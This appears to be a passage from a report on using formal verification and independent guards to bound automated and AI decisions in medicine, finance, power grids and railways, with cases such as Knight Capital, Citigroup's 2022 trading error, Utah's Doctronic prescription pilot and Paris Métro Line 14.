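| Maximum vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg per kg per minute | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Mean blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 356 of 661 (about 54%) |
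| Maximum fluid, above 240 ml per hour | Mean blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres accumulated | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

The AI Clinician recommended three of the four hazardous decisions less often than clinicians had chosen them. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. Overall, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI recommended 20,079, just over 6% fewer. Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a value they found by trial and error. Its hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians' total.

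At 1.9% of the decision points, the retrained AI still recommended a decision that its developers had labelled hazardous. A penalty lowers an action's score, but the action can still have the highest score. A run-time guard could exclude all four hazards, because every threshold refers to a number on the patient's monitor or chart, and the proof would be short. For the two overdoses, the guard could reduce the dose, but for the two underdoses it would have to start a treatment that the AI had not recommended, at a dose someone had chosen in advance.

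The guard would also sometimes be wrong, for example after certain brain haemorrhages, when doctors raise blood pressure on purpose. The records probably also include dying patients whom staff had decided not to treat for low blood pressure, which may explain part of the clinicians' high rates. Medicine has no agreed threshold for low or high pressure either, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of values. A soft limit makes more sense than a hard one for rules like these, because a doctor who knows the reason for an unusual dose can override the warning.

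The comparison counts how often each side broke four rules, and nobody treated a patient on the AI's advice, so it does not show that the AI's patients would have done better. Festor and colleagues note that sepsis has no high-quality simulator for exploring safe limits, so engineers could prove that a dose stays within set limits but very little about its effect.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

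In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI service called Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company during the pilot. The patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The questions cover symptoms, side effects, changes in health and other medicines (Medical Economics, 2026). The system checks for drug interactions and warning signs, then either sends the order to a pharmacy or passes the case to a clinician.

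Much of the contract in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) already resembles a specification. The drug must be on a list of permitted drugs, a licensed provider must have prescribed it before, and the supply must last 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new treatment or change an old one. The list includes psychiatric medicines and birth control, but Doctronic left out all injectable drugs, and the state excludes controlled and addictive substances.

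These rules refer to entries in a database, so programmers could prove that no order that breaks them ever reaches a pharmacy, whatever a patient types into the chat. Encoding the rules takes some care but requires no model of the patient's body. The proof would be useful because people will try to trick a chatbot that can prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that outside testers found potential weaknesses under adversarial use, and that "hard stops" prevent the unauthorised supply of controlled substances.

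A renewal could still be a bad idea if the patient's kidneys have weakened since the last prescription, which the patient may not know. A proof that the system never renews a drug that interacts with another the patient takes would assume that the patient had named every medicine. In May the state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Access would let the proof rest on a better assumption, though records also have gaps.

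The pilot relies on human review to check the medical judgment. For each group of medicines, Doctronic's doctors start by reviewing 250 requests before the pharmacy receives the orders. They review another 1,000 after the orders have gone out. After that, the system works alone and refers the cases that its own rules flag. If all of the first 250 decisions in a group were safe, that would support a rate of dangerous decisions below about 1.2%. If all 1,250 were safe, the limit would fall to about 0.24%.

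In the pilot's first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company reports a figure of 97%, which treats a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second doctor approved it. The reviewers worked from the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss anything it had failed to ask about. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's decisions not to renew overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. Tuning would produce a new version, for which the existing results would be weaker evidence.

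The pilot has moved slowly. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that Doctronic expected to automate fully soon. From January to September the company received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. In the spring, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board, who had learned about the pilot from the news, had asked the state to halt it. The state kept it running and in October approved three more pilots that could also end up running without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

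A draft state law of 24 November would define human review of AI decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards or checking with too little time to judge would not count. By that definition, only the first 250 reviews in each of Doctronic's groups would qualify. Systems that act without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and whoever controls them could face malpractice claims as a doctor can.

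### Why nobody can specify a tumour

An AI that reads scans usually marks a suspicious area, and a radiologist then decides what to report. A missed tumour can be fatal, but a second reader often has days to catch the mistake. As with a stroke on a brain scan, the obstacle to proof is the specification. Somebody would have to define "shows a tumour" in terms of pixel brightness, the only input the program receives.

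Developers use machine learning to detect tumours in scans because they have thousands of labelled examples but no precise definition of what a tumour looks like. A rule such as "a bright region at least 8 mm wide with an irregular edge" would miss a 5 mm tumour and include the scar of an old infection. Adding conditions corrects some errors and introduces others, and radiologists themselves disagree about many scans. If someone did find a formula that worked, the hospital could use it instead of the trained model.

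A deeper problem is that no stated margin of error connects a shadow on a scan to the cells that caused it. A glucose sensor has such a margin, so a proof can assume that the true glucose level lies within that margin of the reading. Doctors usually confirm a tumour by examining a tissue sample under a microscope or by watching how the patient's illness develops, and two nearly identical shadows can lead to different diagnoses.

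Developers test a diagnostic AI by measuring how often it agrees with confirmed diagnoses. Researchers can also prove that small changes to the pixels of a given image will not change a classifier's answer. This is useful against noise and tampering, but the answer may still be wrong.

The radiologist remains the main check on the AI, and legal liability may make that check less independent. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The latter share fell to 48.8% among those who learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who expects jurors to judge this way has a reason to go along with the AI even when it seems mistaken.

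Engineers can still prove that the software handling the scans follows certain rules. They can show that every scan the AI flags enters a radiologist's queue within a minute, that the AI's result stays attached to the right patient, and that a scan from an unapproved type of machine goes to a person instead of the AI.

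## Trading, payments and lending

Financial systems mostly handle numbers already in a database, such as prices, amounts and account balances, so rules about money are often easier to write down than rules about patients. Mistakes rarely kill anyone, but a faulty trading program can cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour.

### From output to execution

Suppose a model predicts that a share price will rise and proposes buying 10,000 shares. An order router splits this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for several exchanges. Pre-trade controls check each order against the firm's limits just before it leaves the firm. The exchange then matches it with an offer to sell, often in less than a millisecond. Exchanges cancel trades only in narrow cases of obvious error, so the firm usually has to undo a mistake by trading in the opposite direction at whatever price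 it can get.

An AI might read a supplier's invoice and propose an amount to pay. Software checks that the supplier is on an approved list and that the amount is within a limit. The bank checks the balance and looks for signs of fraud, often with its own AI. An instant transfer arrives within seconds, and a thief can immediately move the money elsewhere.

A credit model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay. Ordinary code then compares the estimate with a cut-off, applies rules such as a maximum ratio of repayments to income, and offers or refuses the loan. The borrower must still sign a contract before the bank pays out, which can take days.

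| Decision | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Time to step in | Measurable rule? | Trusted environment model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share order | Can ruin the firm and move prices for others | Rarely, except by trading back at a loss | Milliseconds to minutes | Yes for size and exposure, no for wisdom | No |
| Payment | Up to the amount sent | Card payments often, instant transfers seldom | Seconds, unless the bank delays it | Yes for amount and payee, no for fraud | Not needed for amount and payee |
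| Consumer loan | Financial | Mostly, on appeal | Days | Yes for amount and ratio, no for repayment | No |

Share orders have the strongest need for a proved limit, and a limit on their size needs no model of the market.

### Exact limits and contested words

The value of an order is its quantity multiplied by its price, and a program can compare that with a maximum. Total exposure takes more care:

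exposure = sum over all shares of price × (shares held or owed + shares in open orders)

Open orders belong in the sum because they might all be filled before the software can react. Shares owed, known as a short position, are shares the firm has sold without owning. Some firms subtract short positions instead of adding them, which gives a much smaller number. Both versions are exact, but someone has to decide which one measures the risk.

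A payee limit is even simpler, since an account number is either on the approved list or not. But if a fraudster persuades a clerk to change a supplier's account number on the list, the payment will pass the check even though the check has been proved correct.

A bank cannot check in advance that a borrower "will repay", because that depends on future events, such as whether the borrower loses a job. It can instead use a rule it can check today, such as "never lend if the estimated risk of default exceeds 5%". Programmers can prove that the system follows this rule, but the bank can judge the accuracy of the estimates only by whether borrowers later repay. Investment advice is usually required to be "suitable", which depends on the client's aims and tolerance for losses, and a questionnaire captures these only roughly.

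"Fair" has several exact definitions that conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two towns apply for a loan, and 80 from the first town and 60 from the second would repay. A bank that could predict repayment perfectly would approve exactly those 140 people. But it would then approve 80% of applicants from the first town and 60% from the second, which is unfair if fairness means equal approval rates. To approve 70% from each town, it would have to refuse ten people who would repay and lend to ten who would not. Researchers can prove that a trained credit model meets some definitions of fairness, but they cannot prove which definition the bank should use.

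### What regulators already require

In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). Their controls must reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits for each customer and for the whole firm, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

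The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls, a much weaker standard than proof, and it contains no numbers. According to a 2014 summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, SEC staff said that choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment".

The European Union's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. Before deploying a trading algorithm, firms must test it away from the live market and set limits on its orders, positions and number of trading venues. Once a year they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. They also need a kill switch that immediately cancels every unexecuted order. Neither the American nor the European rule exempts orders that come from an AI.

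Banks also manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. From 2011, the main American guidance on this risk was SR 11-7, in which regulators asked banks to have each model checked by people who had not built it and to keep comparing its predictions with what happened. Regulators replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, says that the new guidance still covers validation and monitoring but is not enforceable. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

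The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules without statistical or economic theory behind it. If a bank puts an AI agent behind a policy gate, the guidance therefore covers neither. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers will have to resolve many AI concerns themselves. The regulators plan to ask the industry for information about its use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

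The United Kingdom's SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, is broader. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and it does not exclude AI. The regulator also asks these banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, which could well include a policy gate.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

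Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router. The router contained no AI, but an AI's orders would pass through the same kind of software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

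Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop when the parent order was complete. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth.

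From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the message "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not meant as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server activated the old Power Peg code. In response to 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, so Power Peg started running there too.

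A limit on total exposure would have helped Knight, but a cap on the size of each order would not have, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its total exposure was $6.65 billion, built up at an average of almost $2.5 million a second, though the net figure was only $350 million. The account that held these positions had a limit of $2 million, so an automatic block could have stopped the trading within about a second, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Its staff relied on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits. With a manual kill switch, another 89,000 trades would have gone through for every minute they hesitated.

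An even simpler rule is that child orders must never add up to more than their parent order. If Knight had tried to prove this after moving the counter in 2005, the attempt would have failed and exposed the fault. A proof about the new code in 2012 would have been much less useful, because it would have covered only the seven servers that ran that code. Even an unverified guard between the router and the exchanges would have stopped the excess orders from any server. According to the SEC, having someone double-check the installation could also have averted the loss.

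### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the total in only one field on the screen, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million.

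A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among them. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader could override all at once without reading them. The hard blocks removed orders worth $248 billion. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

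After a few more orders dropped out, an algorithm started selling the remaining $189 billion in slices, a process meant to last all day. Automatic controls suspended most of the orders as they ran. About 14 minutes after the selling began, the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

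| Limit | Its state on the day | Would it have stopped the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight: child orders never exceed the parent order | Missing | Yes |
| Knight: $2 million on the account | Not connected to the router | Yes, almost at once |
| Knight: maximum distance of 9.5% from the market price | Did not apply to these orders | Not by itself |
| Citigroup: hard limit on the value of a basket | Missing in London, $4 billion in New York | Yes |
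| Citigroup: soft limit of $100 million on the value of a basket | Trader overrode it | Only if the trader had stopped |
| Citigroup: hard limit on an order's share of average daily volume | Missing on this route, 95% on another | Yes |
| Citigroup: hard limit of $2 billion on each order | Set too high | In part |
| Citigroup: suspension once a share's price moves 15% | Set too high | In part |

Citigroup had set a hard limit on baskets at its New York desk since 2013 but had not introduced it in London. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and they never reviewed it afterwards. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup restored the 5% threshold, cut the limit on each order to $250 million and adopted New York's basket limit of $4 billion, which is still almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell.

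Both firms needed enforcement more than proof, but at Citigroup a proof attempt might have uncovered the default price. A solver asked to check that the displayed value always equals the number of units times the current price would have returned the case in which the feed is down. The soft limit on the basket had the same weakness, warning only that the total could not be found "due to lack of market data". A complete specification has to state what happens when a price is missing, and the safe choice is to block the order. Citigroup's tests were unlikely to reveal such gaps because, according to the PRA, the firm tested each system separately and did not follow a trade from one system to the next.

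### Proofs about matching rules

Trading venues are well suited to formal verification because their rules concern prices, quantities and times. Passmore and Ignatovich (2017), in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, drew researchers' attention to the field. Sarswat and Singh (2020), in *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets*, argue that venues should be verified first, because if traders can exploit a flaw to jump the queue, the more complex algorithms that depend on the venue cannot be trusted either.

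In 2015 the bank UBS agreed to pay $14 million to settle SEC charges about how it had designed and marketed its dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display its orders. In an early example of formal verification in trading, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, then translated UBS's public description of the pool into about 800 lines of code for Imandra, a verification tool that their company sells.

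The description ranked orders by price first. At equal prices, the larger of two conditional orders, which a trader still has to confirm, went first. In any other pair the earlier order went first, and a firm order won a tie. A worked example that Imandra publishes shows that these rules contradict each other:

| Order at the same price | Type | Shares | Arrival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm | 8,367 | 1797 |
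| B | Conditional | 8,366 | 1797 |
| C | Conditional | 8,365 | 1796 |

Order A beats order B because they arrived together and A is firm. B beats order C because B is larger, and C beats A because C is earlier. No order can come first, so software that sorts by these rules may produce an unpredictable queue. Imandra found this counterexample in 0.04 seconds. It includes a best selling price of −2,437 because no one had specified that prices must be positive, but the same cycle arises at ordinary prices.

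The flaw is in the description, and UBS's actual software may have worked differently. Ignatovich and Passmore acknowledge that the document was ambiguous and that they did not consult UBS about its meaning.

In *Double Auctions*, Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024) went further and tested a real exchange. They studied call auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a while and then executes trades at a single price. Here "fair" means only that nobody trades until everyone with a better price, or the same price and an earlier order, has traded in full. If Ann bids 102 for ten shares, Ben bids 101 for ten, and the only seller offers 15 shares at 100, Ann must get ten and Ben five.

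Garg and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, to prove that their matching program is always fair and trades as many shares as a single price allows. They also proved that any other matching with both properties gives each trader the same number of shares as their program does. A regulator can therefore run the verified program on an exchange's orders and compare each trader's total, without seeing the exchange's code. If any total differs, either the exchange broke the rules or its records are wrong.

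Garg and colleagues tried this on one day's auctions in 100 large stocks at an unnamed exchange, and the program reported violations in three. In each case the exchange had left unmatched an order to sell at any price. The records also contained an update to that order, made in the same microsecond as the auction and at exactly the auction price, which a trader is very unlikely to have entered. They suspect the exchange's own system generated these updates, perhaps under a rule they did not know about. Although the proof was sound, they could not tell whether the exchange had done anything wrong.

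Some financial firms use formal verification for their own software. Kerber, Rowat and Vosloo name the hedge fund Bridgewater and the bank Goldman Sachs as examples in *Using formal verification to develop higher assurance, more maintainable financial software*.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that can hold and move money by itself. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Smart contracts meet most of the criteria for a proved limit. A bug can release all the money in a contract within seconds, usually nobody can reverse the transfer, and anyone can search the public code for mistakes. The important rules often concern exact balances, and the computers that run the contract follow a precise specification.

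Verification has therefore become an established service for contracts that hold a lot of money. In 2020 Runtime Verification, the company behind the procedure for artificial organs, verified the contract through which people deposit money to help run the Ethereum blockchain. It verified the compiled code, so the proof does not rely on the compiler being correct.

A common kind of contract is a pool that lets people exchange one digital token for another. oxarbitrage's *Formal Market Mechanisms*, a developer's project page, lists rules for a model of such a pool. One is that the two reserves multiplied together never fall below their starting value. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 of each token, so the product is 1,000,000, and a trader pays in 100 of token A. The pool keeps a fee of 0.3 and calculates the payout *y* from the other 99.7:

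(1,000 + 99.7) × (1,000 − *y*) = 1,000,000, which gives *y* ≈ 90.66

The reserves are now 1,100 and about 909.34, and the fee has raised their product to about 1,000,273. The same algebra works for every positive payment, so programmers can prove that no sequence of exchanges drains the pool. They also have to prove that the contract rounds in the pool's favour, because it stores whole units and repeated rounding errors can add up.

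The rule does not guarantee the trader a good price. If token A is worth twice as much elsewhere, the pool still pays out 90.66 for it. Many lending contracts also rely on prices supplied from outside the blockchain, so their proofs apply only if nobody has manipulated those prices. Thieves have stolen money even from contracts that had passed audits or partial verification.

### Many programs in one market

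A firm can prove that its position never exceeds a limit whatever the market does, because the position depends only on its own orders and trades. It cannot prove a limit on its losses in the same way, because losses also depend on market prices. A program may be set to sell a share once it falls to 95, but if the price jumps straight from 96 to 80, it cannot sell at 95. Proving a limit on losses therefore requires a model of the market, where other people's programs do most of the trading.

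Suppose ten firms each hold $500 million of the same share. The first firm's program sells everything once the price has fallen by 1%, the second's once it has fallen by 2%, and so on up to 10%. Each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. If an outside event lowers the price by 1%, the first firm sells and each sale triggers the next until the price has fallen by 11%, even though every program has done what its owner proved it would do.

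Proving that this cannot happen would require all ten programs, which the firms keep secret and change often, and a model of how human traders would respond. Passmore (2024), in *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, attributes flash crashes, such as the one that briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in May 2010, to "non-trivial co-dependence of trading algorithms".

Even one firm's orders can have a large effect. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors paid or received the wrong price. Within five minutes of Citigroup's first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says only that the fall "coincided" with the sales, but the sales very likely contributed to it.

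An exchange can enforce price limits better than a trading firm can. After the crash of 2010, American exchanges introduced price bands and trading pauses for individual shares. An exchange could prove that it never executes a trade outside the band, whatever programs its customers use. A pause gives people time to think, but it cannot ensure that anyone will want to buy when trading resumes.

Lending has a slower version of the same problem. If every bank in a country buys the same credit model, an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects cannot borrow from any of them. Each bank could prove that it applied its own rules correctly, but none of those proofs would show that the other banks would reject the applicant too.

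## Power grids, nuclear plants and railways

Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that could have stopped its losses, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. In power grids, nuclear plants and railways, the most important limits are usually built into separate equipment that can override the controller. The controller runs the process as efficiently as it can, while an independent protective system checks for a short list of dangerous conditions and intervenes when one appears.

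### A controller that nobody has to trust

On a power grid, control software decides how much each power station should generate. Protective relays at the ends of each line measure current and voltage. If the readings indicate a fault, the relays open a circuit breaker, often within a tenth of a second. In a nuclear plant, control systems adjust the reactor's power, and a separate trip system shuts the reactor down if power, temperature or pressure passes a limit. On a railway, a dispatcher or a scheduling program requests a route for a train. The interlocking, the logic that controls the signals and points, rejects the request if another train could be in the way.

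The protective system does not depend on how the controller reached its decision. Engineers can therefore let an AI optimise the process without trusting it, just as the cap on the infusion pump held for any proposed rate. Separating control from protection is mandatory in the Canadian nuclear industry. Wassyng and Lawford explain in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* that this lets the shutdown computers handle safety alone.

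The quality of the controller still matters, because protective systems can fail. Suppose a conventional controller lets the pressure in a vessel rise too far once in ten years, and the protective system fails on one such occasion in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. An AI that saves energy by running closer to the limit might let the pressure rise too far ten times a year. With the same protective system, an accident would then happen about once in 100 years.

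### Where the separation fails

A stopped train is safe, and so is a reactor that has shut down, as long as its cooling works, but a power grid has no such safe state because disconnecting parts of it is itself harmful. Each relay protects one piece of equipment, and when it disconnects a line, the power shifts to other lines.

Grid operators guard against this with the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component without further failures. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 240 megawatts to a city, or 80 each. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 each. They overheat, relays disconnect them, and the city loses power. The rule therefore allows only 200 megawatts across the three lines. After a failure, operators must adjust the grid so that it could survive another, and in North America they typically have 30 minutes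 to do it.

Software checks the rule every few minutes by simulating the loss of each component in turn. A grid with 10,000 components needs 10,000 simulations. Checking every pair of failures would take about 50 million, so operators check only selected pairs, such as two lines on the same towers.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Several lines in Ohio had sagged into trees over the course of an hour. The local operator's alarm software had failed without anyone noticing, so nobody restored the safety margin. A relay then disconnected an overloaded line that had no fault, because high current with low voltage resembles a distant short circuit. Within minutes the failures spread across eight states and Ontario, even though most relays worked as designed.

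An AI that redirects power by opening and closing breakers could cause a similar cascade even if each command stayed within every relay's limits. A safeguard would have to simulate the whole grid before each command. Engineers trust the equations used, but the result also depends on an accurate record of which lines are in service, and in 2003 that record was partly wrong.

Protective systems also miss harm that builds up slowly, because they mostly compare present readings with fixed limits. By a common rule of thumb, the insulation in a transformer ages twice as fast for every 6 °C rise in temperature. If an AI runs a transformer 12 °C hotter than before but below its trip temperature, a unit meant to last 40 years may last ten. Engineers can add a limit on accumulated ageing and prove that the controller obeys it, but only if they have identified ageing as a hazard.

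An AI model can also drift. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with eight partner agencies from seven countries, warns that a model can lose accuracy when a plant changes its processes and the new data no longer resembles the training data.

An AI that only gives advice cannot move a valve or open a breaker, but it effectively controls the equipment if the operator approves every recommendation. CISA warns that operators who rely on an AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. False alarms may have the opposite effect and lead operators to ignore the AI. If a generator develops a fault on one day in 1,000, and an AI catches every fault but also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days,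 it will raise about 11 alarms in 1,000 days, and ten of them will be false.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and several industries have their own versions of it. It grades protective functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Each level has two targets, and which one applies depends on how often the function has to act.

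| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

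The protective system on the pressure vessel fails one time in 1,000, which puts it on the border between levels 2 and 3. Once the AI controller triggers it ten times a year, the hourly targets apply instead, and the engineers have to reassess it.

Engineers can calculate these figures for hardware from the failure rates of its parts, but for software they would have to run tests. By the 3 ÷ *p* rule, meeting even the easiest hourly target, for level 1, would take 34 years of testing without a failure. The standard therefore lists development methods for each level instead of asking for a measured failure rate. A level 3 label on software describes how a team built it, and usually nobody has measured how often it fails.

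In the 2010 edition, formal methods are "recommended" at levels 2 and 3 and "highly recommended" at level 4, where a team that doesn't use them must justify that choice. The edition mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults during operation, and advises against it at levels 2 to 4. It contains no method for assessing a neural network that performs a safety function.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, addresses this gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. It also sorts AI techniques into those that existing safety standards are enough to assess, those that could be assessed with additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements.

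Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part in May 2024, and the examples part was still a committee draft when a round of comments closed in April 2026. For now, a conventional safety function around an AI is much easier to certify than a safety function that contains AI, because the established methods still apply to the conventional function.

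### Which decisions AI makes today

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices them, and to set thresholds at which the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual control. To keep attackers out, CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in.

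Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person sees only what the AI reports. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, separate temperature sensors or their own senses. An operator can hear a pump grinding even if the AI reports it as healthy, but these checks work less well for a proposal to switch 12 breakers across a region, which nobody can check without a simulation.

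The five criteria for a proved limit give these results for six decisions:

| Decision | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Time to step in | Measurable rule? | Trusted environment model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch (how much each station generates) | Usually financial, at worst a blackout | Mostly, at the next dispatch | Minutes | Yes, line limits and N−1 | Yes, except for demand and weather |
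| Grid switching | Can black out a region | Partly, by reconnecting | Often under a second | Yes, line limits and N−1 | Yes, if the record of lines in service is right |
| Reactor protection | Can release radioactivity | No, if it fails to act | Seconds | Yes, power, temperature and pressure | Yes |
| Train control | Can kill many people | No | Seconds | Yes, position and speed | Yes, except for people and objects on the track |
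| Water dosing | Can make a town ill | Partly, by flushing the pipes | Often hours | Yes for the dose, less for slow corrosion | In part |
| Demand forecast | Usually financial, at worst a shortage | Mostly, with reserve power | Minutes to a day | No | No |

The case for formal verification is strongest in reactor protection and train control, where AI has the least control. Automatic shutdown systems in commercial reactors use fixed logic. Driverless metros run on conventional software, although railways are testing AI that recognises obstacles in camera images.

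Grid companies have used neural networks to forecast demand since the 1990s. Nobody can prove that a forecast is right, so operators keep power stations in reserve. The forecasts feed into dispatch software that uses conventional optimisation, and researchers have trained and partly verified neural networks that could do the optimisation faster. The French operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents manage switching on a simulated grid, but people generally make these decisions in control rooms.

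Some waterworks use neural networks to suggest or set the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together. A dosing pump with a fixed maximum resembles the infusion pump, so the same short proof would cover it. A disinfectant such as chlorine also needs a minimum dose, because too little leaves germs alive.

According to CISA, predictive machine learning is used near the equipment, while language models are used mostly in business offices. CISA adds that some local controllers now run small trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads and maintain "a known safe state". Maintaining a safe state is close to a safety function, so the lack of a standard matters most for that use.

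Britain's research agency ARIA had planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in physical systems. The web page for its £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists balancing supply and demand on the grid as a possible use. But ARIA cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity because AI was advancing faster than it had expected.

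### Paris Métro Line 14

Driverless trains have run on Line 14 of the Paris Métro since October 1998. The system divides the track into blocks, and only one train may occupy a block at a time. Trackside computers calculate which blocks are occupied and send each driverless train a target, a point it must not pass.

The manufacturer, Matra Transport, wrote the safety software using the B method. Engineers start with an abstract model and a set of rules that must always hold, such as "no two trains are in the same block". They rewrite the model in several steps, bringing it closer to ordinary code each time, until a tool can translate it into a programming language. At every step, the tool generates small statements to prove, called proof obligations. Some state that if the rules hold before an operation, they also hold after it. Others state that the more detailed version does only what the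 previous version allowed.

*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that Line 14's developers proved all 27,800 proof obligations from about 115,000 lines of B. The manufacturer dropped its unit and integration tests and kept only tests of complete functions. For software of this kind, the proof tool automatically proves 83% of some 23,000 obligations and leaves about 3,900 for people to work through, according to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), a paper by the tool's vendor.

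The vendor's paper also states that nobody found any bugs after the proof was complete, either in testing or in service. Malhotra and colleagues repeat the claim about service when arguing for verified artificial organs. But Boulanger and Gallardo, who worked on an independent check for RATP, the Métro's operator, report that RATP's team ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulator, made 400 criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety software. The manufacturer corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the final version.

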